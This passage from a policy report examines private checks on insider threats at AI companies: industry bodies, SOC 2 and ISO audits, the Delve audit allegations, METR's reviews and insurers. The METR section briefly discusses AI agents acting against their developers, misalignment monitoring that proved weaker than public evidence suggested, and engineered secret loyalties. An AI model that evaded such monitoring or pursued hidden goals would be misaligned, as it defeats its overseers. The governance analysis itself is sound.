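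Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), drew on more than a hundred interviews and concluded that INPO had transformed nuclear safety. His main explanation, reflected in the title, was that another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all the utilities, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their reactors. Members of Responsible Care also shared a reputation, but it depended on what the public believed about pollution, and an association can try to change those beliefs through publicity instead of reducing pollution.

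Rees also thought it mattered that a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, backed INPO. He called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox recount that INPO twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and that in one of those cases the commission inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much INPO depended on the regulator. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but its owner did too little in response. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's president and chief executive both left soon afterwards. This is a rare case of an industry body helping to remove the head of a member company, and it happened only after the regulator had closed the plant.

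The evidence for INPO's success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Every American nuclear utility joined, so researchers have no outsiders to compare with the members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is common in industries with few companies, where nearly all join at about the same time. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Rees's explanation is convincing, but it relies on interviews about one industry. The arrangement has lasted, though, and INPO helped the commission prepare *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026), which describes American nuclear safety to other governments.

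### When self-policing is more than symbolic

Two industries are too few to show that a regulator makes the difference. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested the idea on a much larger group. They followed American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 and asked which of those that had committed to finding and correcting their own violations did so.

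Facilities were more likely to keep their commitments to regulate themselves if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to do so if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because those that volunteered were more willing to change. Facilities with a poor record of obeying the law were much less likely to keep their word. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can add to ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

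The finding about competitors is especially relevant to AI, because a company in a race can more easily keep its promises if someone is also checking its rivals. The finding about poor compliers is less encouraging, because voluntary promises are least likely to change the companies that most need to change, such as those whose leaders already ignore their own access rules.

### The Frontier Model Forum

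The closest thing to INPO in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025), the forum works on biological risks, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and the safety frameworks in which companies say how they will handle dangerous capabilities.

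In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, from February 2026, says they have done so. The threats include attempts to access or manipulate a model without permission, so a company could use the agreement to warn the others about an employee who tried to copy its weights. But sharing is voluntary, and the Forum acknowledged in a May 2026 brief that uncertainty about what companies may legally share can get in the way.

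The Frontier Model Forum has paid more attention to outside attackers and dangerous capabilities than to insiders. None of the headlines it lists as its latest news from April 2024 to February 2026 mentions insiders, though its security work may cover some controls that also apply to them.

The Forum does not appear to have any power to punish a member, and it has not announced any inspections or ratings. It could presumably expel a company, but the company would lose little except shared information and some goodwill. Competition law also limits the penalties that rivals can agree to impose on each other. The table compares the Forum with the two older bodies.

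| | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 chemical companies in the late 1990s | All American nuclear utilities | Six AI companies at the end of 2024 |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation | Very strong |
| Who checks them | The companies themselves, then outside auditors from 2005 | Experts from INPO and other utilities | Nobody, as far as is publicly known |
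| Pressure on a bad member | Embarrassment, and a threat of expulsion that the association had not used by 2000 | Other chief executives, insurers and the regulator | Mostly embarrassment |

The Forum's small membership makes it more like INPO than Responsible Care. AI companies may also be hostages of each other, because a disaster at one could lead governments to restrict them all. But nuclear utilities mostly served separate areas, so a utility lost nothing by helping another run its reactor better. An AI company that let a rival's engineers inspect its security would reveal where it keeps its secrets and how it protects them. An INPO for AI would therefore probably need its own inspectors, with no ties to any member. It would also need a regulator to call if a chief executive ignored the inspectors.

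### What AI companies did about their 2023 promises

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights, including by limiting access to people whose jobs require it and setting up "a robust insider threat detection program". The commitments had no penalties, and nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept them.

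In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored all 16 participating companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent of them, and the whole team settled the rest. The companies averaged 53 percent, with scores ranging from 83 percent for OpenAI to 13 percent for Apple.

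The companies averaged 17 percent on securing model weights, the lowest of the eight commitments. The table shows which companies had published evidence for each part of that commitment.

| Company | Cybersecurity for the weights | Programme to detect insider threats | Access only for staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
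| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| The other 11 companies | No | No | No |

(The study contradicts itself about Palantir, a data analysis company. Its text gives Palantir zero, as here, but its charts give it full marks, which would raise the average to 23 percent.)

A "no" means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have had the control anyway. Companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and publishing too much could help a thief. Anthropic, for example, described tools for managing access but did not specifically say it limited access to the weights. Some of the 11 companies with no points hardly develop models at all, so the promise never suited them. The results therefore don't establish that only one company in 16 was watching for insider threats.

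But the low scores show that the public could not tell whether most companies had kept the promise, so a company that kept it got little credit. Wang and colleagues think companies could disclose more without weakening their security, since at least one company had published evidence for each of the three controls. They recommend that future commitments state what counts as keeping them and require companies to report what they have done, perhaps after six months.

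Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 percent across all the commitments, compared with 41 percent for the other companies. This difference may not be due to the Forum. Its members include the leading AI developers, which had more to report and faced more public scrutiny. All six members were also among the first seven companies to make the commitments. The scoring favoured them too, because companies could earn points on two of the 30 questions by belonging to the Forum. That could explain up to 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points between the two groups.

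Because companies choose whether to join, comparing members with non-members can mislead in either direction. The chemical companies that joined Responsible Care were unusually dirty, which could have made the programme look worse than it was. The AI companies that joined the Forum probably already had more safety work to publish, which makes the Forum look better. Comparing the same companies before and after they joined would be fairer, and researchers could try this with Amazon and Meta.

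Even that comparison would mostly measure what companies publish. The law required chemical plants to report their emissions, so King and Lenox could measure the harm that Responsible Care was supposed to reduce. AI companies publish no comparable count of attempts to copy weights or get around a second approver. Someone would have to test the controls from inside the company, for example by checking whether an ordinary engineer's account can copy the weights unnoticed. The 2023 commitments did not require such a test, though companies have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord of 2026, which is also voluntary.

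## Audits: experiments on auditors, and what SOC 2 and ISO 27001 check

An auditor can read access logs that a company would never publish, so customers and industry bodies don't have to rely on the company's own claims about its insider controls. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who finds too many problems may lose the client, and a reputation for leniency may attract new ones. A field experiment in India measured how much this arrangement can distort audits and how much a different one improves them.

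### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in Gujarat, a state in western India, have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams needed a new licence every two years, and it could lose that licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, plants could buy an audit for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

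Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in two industrial regions. They left 240 plants under the old rules and randomly chose 233 for the new ones, which ran through 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so plants could not shop for a lenient one.
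- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, compared with the $480 or so that plants under the old rules reported paying.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

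Near the end, the engineers also made surprise visits to some of the plants under the old rules. About 56 percent of their readings met the legal limits, compared with almost 85 percent of the readings the auditors had reported. For particles in smoke, the auditors had reported 73 percent of readings just below the limit, while the engineers found 19 percent in that range.

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to it, so differences in auditor quality can't explain the drop.

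Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the fall was only 0.11. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Duflo and colleagues think the dirtiest plants responded most because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity, and it had disconnected about a tenth of these plants in the year before the experiment. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that honest audits change behaviour when a state can punish what they reveal, but it did not test audits that only customers would act on.

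It also can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, since the researchers tested them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But each change probably works better with the others. Without rechecks, better-paid auditors could still take bribes, and if rechecks were the only change, auditors could still profit from a reputation for leniency.

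AI companies could copy the random assignment and the common pool fairly easily, but rechecking would be harder. A second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney, but a second auditor who rereads the same access logs will miss whatever somebody kept out of them, just as the first auditor did. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical solution by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor sometimes creates a problem on purpose to see whether the monitor reports it. An AI company's board could have a trusted engineer try to copy a file of dummy weights, then check whether the log reviewers notice and whether the auditor mentions it.

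### How SOC 2 and ISO 27001 work

Business customers of software companies mostly rely on a type of audit called SOC 2. It produces an attestation, which is a report by an outside auditor on whether a company's stated controls exist and worked during a period. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for American accountants, sets the standard, and only licensed accounting firms can sign a report. According to Underhill (2026), in *SOC 2 Compliance Is Reshaping Enterprise Procurement*, buyers increasingly use these reports to judge a supplier's security. An examination goes roughly like this:

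1. The company decides which system the report will cover, such as its chatbot for businesses. Security is a compulsory subject, while availability, correct processing, confidentiality and privacy are optional.
2. The company describes the system and lists its own controls. The AICPA's criteria set goals, such as limiting access to people who need it, and the company decides how to meet them.
3. The company hires and pays an accounting firm.
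4. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were in place and well designed on a single date. For a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months.
5. The auditor interviews staff, inspects settings and checks samples of records, such as 25 requests for access.
6. The auditor lists each failure as an exception. A report can contain exceptions and still reach a favourable conclusion if the company met the criteria overall.
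7. The company shows the report to customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion about controls that the audited company chose. It isn't a certification, according to notes to a Journal of Accountancy podcast, though suppliers often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, does lead to a certificate. The company again sets the scope. It assesses its own risks, picks controls from a list of 93 and explains which ones it left out. A certification body, which the company also pays, reviews the documents and then visits to see whether staff do what the documents describe. A serious failure holds up the certificate until the company fixes it. The certificate lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. Customers learn even less from the certificate than from a SOC 2 report,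 because it doesn't list the tests or their results.

Both audits rely on samples, which are much better at catching repeated violations than a single one. Suppose a company approves 2,000 requests for access to its weights in a year, and the auditor checks 25. If staff skipped the second approval for 100 of the requests, the sample has about a 72 percent chance of including at least one of those. If an insider skipped it only once, the chance is 1.25 percent. If the insider copied the weights without making a request, the copying would not appear in any sample of requests.

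The choice of scope may matter more than the sample. By the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates for products or cloud services they sell to businesses. Anthropic also had a certificate under ISO 42001, a newer standard for how organisations manage AI. But a report about a chatbot for businesses might not cover the research computers on which the company trains and stores unreleased models. Outsiders usually can't check, because the companies share the full reports only with customers and others who sign up to see them. A customer who gets a report can look in its description of the system for any mention of training or unreleased weights.

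### One administrator with access to the weights

Suppose the scope does include those computers, and one administrator runs the servers that store the company's weights. The SOC 2 criteria and ISO 27001 both cover access, logging and approval of changes. The table shows how an ordinary audit would probably handle each.

| Control | What the auditor would test | What the test could miss |
|---|---|---|
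| Access | Whether someone approved the administrator's rights, whether managers regularly review who has such rights, and whether people who leave lose them | A copy that the administrator makes using rights they properly hold |
| Logging | Whether the servers keep logs, and whether staff followed up a sample of alerts | A download that sets off no alert, or logs that the administrator can edit or switch off |
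| Change approval | Whether a second person approved each change in a sample | An approver who didn't read the change, or a change to training data that never goes through code review |

These tests are still useful because they would catch a company that gives hundreds of people administrator rights or keeps no logs, both of which make theft much easier. A careful auditor could also close some of the gaps, for example by asking whether the logs go to a separate system that the administrator can't alter. But the criteria don't require the company to choose that control.

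A chief executive could get past all three controls without breaking any of them. Suppose the chief executive tells the head of security to give an aide unmonitored use of the strongest internal model. The aide files a request, the head of security approves it, and the system records the approval. If the auditor sampled that request, the auditor would count it as evidence that the control worked.

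Standards for financial statement audits require auditors to assume that managers at any company might override the controls, so auditors look for odd accounting entries. Under the SOC 2 criteria, auditors do check whether a board independent of management oversees the controls. But they can often do this by reading the board's minutes, which will show nothing wrong if the board never heard about the aide. A useful test would start from a list of every account that can reach the weights or an unguarded model, including the executives' accounts. The auditor would then check that unusual use of those accounts alerts someone the chief executive cannot dismiss.

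### How strong the controls are

SOC 2 and ISO 27001 don't grade a company by the attackers it could stop. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a scale that does in a 2024 report on securing model weights. Its five security levels rise with the attacker:

- Level 1 should stop amateurs.
- Level 2 should stop professionals who make opportunistic attempts.
- Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders.
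- Level 4 should stop the standard operations of the most capable state agencies.
- Level 5 should stop those agencies' top-priority operations.

RAND's advice includes keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, running an insider threat programme and hiring outsiders to try to steal the weights. A company could get a clean SOC 2 report at almost any of these levels, because the auditor checks the company's own list of controls. An administrator who could steal the weights may pass every test in the table above.

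Even companies that use a scale like this can leave insiders out. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it required two people to authorise access to its weights and was limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which would make a huge file slow to steal. In the same month, it changed its policy so that this standard of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was being honest about a hard problem, but sophisticated insiders are the most important group for this report's question.

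RAND's scale also measures only protection against theft, so it doesn't cover a chief executive who misuses a model on the company's own computers.

### The Delve affair

All of this assumes that the auditor does the work. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes a market where this is less certain than it was. Dozens of software companies now promise to get a customer through SOC 2 in weeks or even hours. They can't sign reports themselves, so some send their customers to small accounting firms that sign in bulk. One accountant told the journal that these firms' reports are often identical except for the client's logo. As in Gujarat, auditors who take more time struggle to match the price.

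In March 2026, an anonymous writer who claims to have worked for a customer of Delve, one of these software companies, accused it of faking audits (deepdelver, 2026, *Delve*). The writer analysed leaked files that included 494 SOC 2 reports. In 493 of them, the section that should describe the company's own security contained the same sentence about scanning devices.

The test results are much harder to explain innocently than the shared boilerplate, which can arise because many small software companies use the same cloud services and similar controls. All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test four particular controls because no relevant event had occurred. According to the reports, none of these companies had a security incident, lost a customer or made a significant change in key staff during the period. If each company had a 90 percent chance of making no such change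 in staff, the chance that all 259 made none would be about 1 in 700 billion. deepdelver also found drafts that already contained the auditor's conclusions while the client's description of its system was still blank.

The price was another warning. According to deepdelver, Delve asked for $15,000, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer threatened to go elsewhere, and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a company's systems. If the whole $6,000 had paid for the test, the experts would have earned $30 an hour. The test never took place, according to deepdelver.

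Delve denied the allegations. It said that it does not fake evidence or sign audit reports, that its templates only help customers to prepare, and that independent, licensed firms examine the evidence and issue the reports. It offered customers a new audit and a penetration test for free. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, quoted the founders' claim that the leak was "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower". Delve's chief executive had earlier described the leaked files as drafts, so the signed versions could in principle differ. But even if the writer wanted to harm Delve, that wouldn't explain why the same test results appear 259 times.

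After the story came out, Y Combinator, the startup investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it, as Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator* reported. Delve also lost a customer, LiteLLM, whose software connects applications to AI models. Hackers had put malware that steals passwords and keys into the free version of LiteLLM's software. AIChief's *AI Gateway LiteLLM Cuts Ties with Controversial Delve* reported that LiteLLM had earlier obtained two security certifications and would now get new ones through another firm and another auditor.

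The breach does not prove that the certifications were false, since an honestly audited company can also be hacked. Lawyers will face the same difficulty with Mercor, which supplies data to several leading AI companies. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* (2026) counts five lawsuits within a week of a breach there and blames fraudulent audits. But Captain Compliance is a compliance vendor, and the class action it describes accuses Mercor of lacking basic protections, a claim that a court would still have to confirm.

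The most worrying part is how the affair came to light. Hundreds of companies had shown these reports to their customers, who were supposed to do the checking. Each customer saw one report, which looked normal. It took a leak of the full set to reveal that the reports were the same.

The AICPA has responded through peer review, which accounting firms in the United States already undergo. Another firm examines a selection of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) explains that reviewers should now often take about five SOC 2 jobs from a firm that looks risky, compare the reports, and fail jobs with identical risk assessments and tests. The AICPA is also revising the standards behind SOC 2, but had not issued a final version by August 22, according to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2* (2026).

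Peer review should catch copied reports, but it is much weaker than the rechecks in Gujarat, where engineers returned to the plant and measured again. A peer reviewer mostly reads the first auditor's files, so an original, carefully written report about controls that don't work could still pass.

### Outside reviewers inside the company

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has examined AI companies more deeply than an accountant would. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' wishes.

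In August, Anthropic published a risk report concluding that catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals nobody intended, was unlikely. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

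Jurkovic and colleagues asked whether the monitoring was good enough to support Anthropic's claims. That is more useful than asking whether it existed and ran as described, as a SOC 2 auditor would have done. However, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR saw much more for its next review, including extensive private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. This time, Anthropic used its right to redact. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic removed most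 of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

A few weeks before METR published those two reports, Anthropic began giving reviewers more permanent access. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from October 15, six METR staff members had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's risk team, along with company computers and desks. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis. Amodei had promised such access in September, comparing it to regulators' practice of placing supervisors inside banks.

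Gyges (2026) rejects that comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, and that it is too close to Anthropic because some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges also argues that Anthropic can take back whatever authority it gives METR. This last point seems right to me, and it matters most for restraining leaders. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, but a chief executive with something to hide could end METR's access. It would at least be hard to do that quietly, and six people who work in the building are more likely to hear about a strange order than an accountant who samples 25 requests.

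However, these reviews have mostly looked for misbehaving AI systems and have hardly examined people. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does address deliberately engineered misalignment, which is close to Forethought's worry about secret loyalties, and argues that the risk is low. That argument and the part on the security of the weights each take up less than a page of a report more than 80 pages long.

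### The proposal for frontier AI audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular, deep audits. Its contributors include Ball, Stix, Weil and Trout, though they may not agree with everything in it. An auditor would examine the whole company, including the models it uses only internally, its security and how it makes safety decisions. The auditor would need private information such as the workings of the models, training records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Several of these would help to catch misconduct by a leader. For instance, an unexplained block of computing power might be the first sign of a secret training run.

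The proposal has four levels of assurance. At Level 1, which the proposal calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives auditors more access and relies less on trusting the company, and Brundage and colleagues want the leading companies to reach it soon. At Level 4, the auditor could rule out any serious deception by the company. A chief executive planning to misuse the company's models would deceive the auditor, so this case needs Level 4 or something near it. Brundage and colleagues say Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

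The proposal would also weaken the company's hold over its auditor. Standard terms would make it harder to shop for a lenient one, people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms, and researchers would urgently look for other ways to pay auditors. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work, under standards that the government approves. These measures closely resemble the Gujarat reforms, and for the same reasons they would probably work better together than separately. Audit findings would also lapse when the facts behind them change, which suits companies that alter their systems every week.

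Nobody has run a Gujarat-style experiment on security auditors, so the size of the plan's benefit is a guess. Six companies agreed under the White House Accord to hire auditors by the end of 2026, and rechecking those auditors' work could provide a first test if the companies allow it.

### What customers can demand

Customers can write demands into their contracts without waiting for a new system, but many don't. deepdelver recalls that quite a few large companies never opened the SOC 2 report they had asked for. Others asked to see the penetration test or the latest risk assessment, which deepdelver's company could not honestly provide, and it lost several deals. This is one anonymous account, but it suggests that customers can learn more from a few specific questions than from the report.

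A customer of an AI company that cares about insiders could ask for these things:

- A SOC 2 report whose scope includes the computers that store and train unreleased models.
- The number of people who can copy the weights or use a model without safeguards, and whether the chief executive is one of them.
- The result of a recent exercise in which a tester with an ordinary employee's account tried to take the weights.
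- A promise that reviewers outside the chief executive's control will see the logs of executives' accounts.

For the harder items, accountants already offer a suitable format called agreed-upon procedures. The parties decide which checks the accountant will make, and the accountant reports the results without giving a general opinion. The customer would then set the test, whereas the company sets it in SOC 2. Certificates made for AI may also help. The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA is piloting one with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and expects to launch it fully in early 2027. Insurers could use it to decide whom to cover.

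Cost is an obstacle for a single customer. If a serious test of insider controls costs $2 million, a bank that spends $5 million a year on AI services won't pay for it, and would prefer that some other customer did. A hundred such banks could share the cost for $20,000 each. They could also let a third party draw the auditor at random from a list, which would give them the most important part of the Gujarat system without waiting for a law. (The figures are invented, but security tests of this kind are expensive and their results would be equally useful to every customer.)

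Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and other financial firms to obtain rights of access, inspection and audit from technology suppliers that support their critical functions. An AI company that wants this business has to agree. The rights are written into a private contract, but the bank insists on them because its own regulator would otherwise object.

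Even so, a bank's right to audit normally covers only the service it buys. The AI company can reasonably argue that an unreleased model does not concern the bank, and that giving inspectors from hundreds of customers access to the weights would create hundreds of new insiders. A single shared auditor would reduce that danger. A government that buys AI for its army could probably demand broader audit rights than a bank, since it has security-cleared inspectors and a direct interest in whether the models have a hidden loyalty.

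If the audit finds a problem, a customer can refuse to buy until the company fixes it. That is probably enough to get a neglected logging system repaired. But if the auditor finds that the chief executive has been training a model in secret, the customer can cancel its contract but cannot switch off the computers.

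## Insurers as private regulators

An insurer has a stronger reason than a customer to check a company's insider controls, because the insurer pays if those controls fail. It can also raise the company's premium a little for each weakness it finds, whereas a customer mostly has to choose between staying and leaving.

### How an insurer could enforce insider controls

Suppose an AI company wants insurance in case an employee steals customers' data or secretly alters a model, and the customers sue. The insurer could press for insider controls in several ways:

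1. Before selling the policy, it asks who can copy the weights, who reads the logs and who can overrule the second approver. It can turn the company down if the answers are poor.
2. It writes conditions into the policy, such as two-person approval for any access to the weights.
3. It charges less if the company has strong controls, and more after a loss.
4. It sends inspectors, who might test whether an ordinary employee's account can reach the weights.
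5. After a loss, it can refuse to pay if the company lied or broke a condition. It can also refuse to renew the policy.

Insurers can screen applicants much more cheaply because they can refuse to pay claims. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue explain in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that insurers often accept an applicant's answers and investigate them only if a claim comes in. A company that falsely reported having two-person approval could then lose its cover when it claimed for a theft. This gives companies a good reason to answer honestly, but the insurer discovers a lie only after the theft.

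Losing a policy can cost a company more than the policy would have paid out. Trout notes that AI developers practically need general liability and cyber insurance to sell to business customers, so a company that no insurer would cover might lose those customers.

### Whether insurance reduces harm

Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) argues that insurers can more than offset moral hazard, economists' usual worry that people take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any accident it prevents. Competition pushes it to find cheap precautions so that it can offer lower premiums. It also sees claims from many policyholders and loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas a government agency inspects only a small sample and does not lose money when it makes a mistake.

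Advocates of insurers as private regulators draw most of their evidence from everyday accidents. Car insurers give discounts of up to about 20 percent for a device that helps police find stolen cars, and they crash-tested cars long before the government published its own ratings. Insurers also developed many of the fire standards that builders and lawmakers later adopted. The Cato Institute article cites some direct evidence that workplaces, especially at larger firms, became safer when insurers charged employers according to their injury records.

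Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also legal scholars, replied in 2022 that insurers mostly limit the harm that insurance itself causes. Suppose insurance makes a delivery company's drivers less careful, so their accidents rise from 100 a year to 120, and the insurer's discounts then cut them to 110. The insurer has prevented ten accidents, but there are still ten more than there would be without insurance. Abraham and Schwarcz also point out that an insurer that pays to make its customers safer may lose them to a rival that can charge less because it didn't pay for the improvement.

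Several studies that Trout collects support the sceptics. One found strong evidence that car insurance makes drivers less careful. Another found that insurers who cover employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on how to avoid lawsuits. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution also seems to make some firms less careful, but insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills, appears to reduce harm. The optimists' examples show that insurers can spread good precautions, but few of them compare the result with what would have happened without insurance. The pollution studies make that comparison, and they suggest that insurers have the best chance of reducing harm when a single loss could be very expensive.

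### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest existing test, because it covers data theft and depends on many of the same controls. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to help the market grow, hoping that insurers would push companies to improve their security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to improve security.

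Insurers mostly assess security through long questionnaires, which miss a lot. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, yet forget to switch it on for some old accounts. Because security is hard to judge, most insurers set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so a careful company pays about the same as a careless one of the same size. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed incident reports because people suing the policyholder could obtain them.

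Insurers do have one well-known success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness in the 2010s with making multi-factor authentication standard. They could probably also make two-person approval of access to model weights standard, which is just as easy to require, but checking that nobody can get around it would be much harder.

Cyber insurers have made money despite poor security checks. In 2017, the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion in insured losses, but American cyber insurers' losses that year came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums. Trout takes such figures as a sign that insurers judge the total risk fairly well, but concedes that they are weak evidence that insurers price each company's risk correctly. An insurer can profit even if it misprices individual companies' risks, but a company has little financial reason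 to improve its insider controls unless doing so lowers its own premium.

### Nuclear insurance

Insurers come closest to being regulators in the American nuclear industry. They would not cover the first commercial reactors at a price utilities could afford. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made insurance compulsory and had the government cover losses above a certain size. Insurers then pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers, which covers harm to the public. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge based on what it finds.

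These insurers seem to judge the risk well. According to Trout, their surcharges correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index from INPO, the industry's inspection body. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running a reactor. A government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000 years. When the regulator reviewed actual accidents in 1992, the insurers' estimate proved more accurate.

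The operators also insure one another through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that they own. Since 1975, the law has required every operator to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. That duty alone did not lead them to police each other. Trout observes that they set up the mutual and INPO, and began paying premiums in advance, only after the Three Mile Island accident.

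As with INPO, nobody can separate the insurers' effect on safety from the regulator's. The state also did much to create this market by requiring the insurance and taking on the largest losses.

### Trout's test for frontier AI

Trout asks whether AI companies take too little care for reasons an insurer could correct, and whether insurers would do so. The table gives his main conditions and verdicts. The first five conditions concern the companies and the rest the insurers.

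| Insurance can reduce harm if | Verdict for frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Companies could not pay for the harm they cause | A minor reason. The largest could pay $20 billion, about the most that anyone can insure, though some start-ups could not |
| Competition leaves too little money for safety | A strong reason, mainly for research on rare catastrophes |
| One company's safety work also benefits its rivals | A strong reason, because a disaster at one company would hurt them all |
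| Companies expect the government to rescue them | Increasingly likely, but insurance may not change it much |
| Leaders underestimate the danger | A strong reason, because founders tend to be overconfident and insurers cautious |
| Insurers have a few large policies to watch | True if the law requires cover only from the leading developers |
| Insurers can measure the risk and predict the law | Mostly false, because there are few past losses and almost no court decisions |
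| The insurer is a specialist, ideally a mutual | True only if someone creates one |
| Rival insurers can't copy its safety work | Likely if a single insurer serves the whole market |

He concludes that insurance could make catastrophes less likely, but only if the government intervenes. He thinks it would help much less with ordinary product faults, because customers already punish companies for those.

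Trout argues that money is not the main problem. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $80 billion in cash in case of an accident, and his gut feeling is that they would not. If he is right, a higher premium would not change their behaviour much either, and an insurer would have to rely on its conditions and inspections.

On deliberate harm, he says only that insurers find it significantly harder to reduce losses from misuse and crime than from accidents. This seriously limits how much insurers can contribute to insider controls, because almost everything those controls guard against is deliberate.

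### Employees who steal and leaders who do

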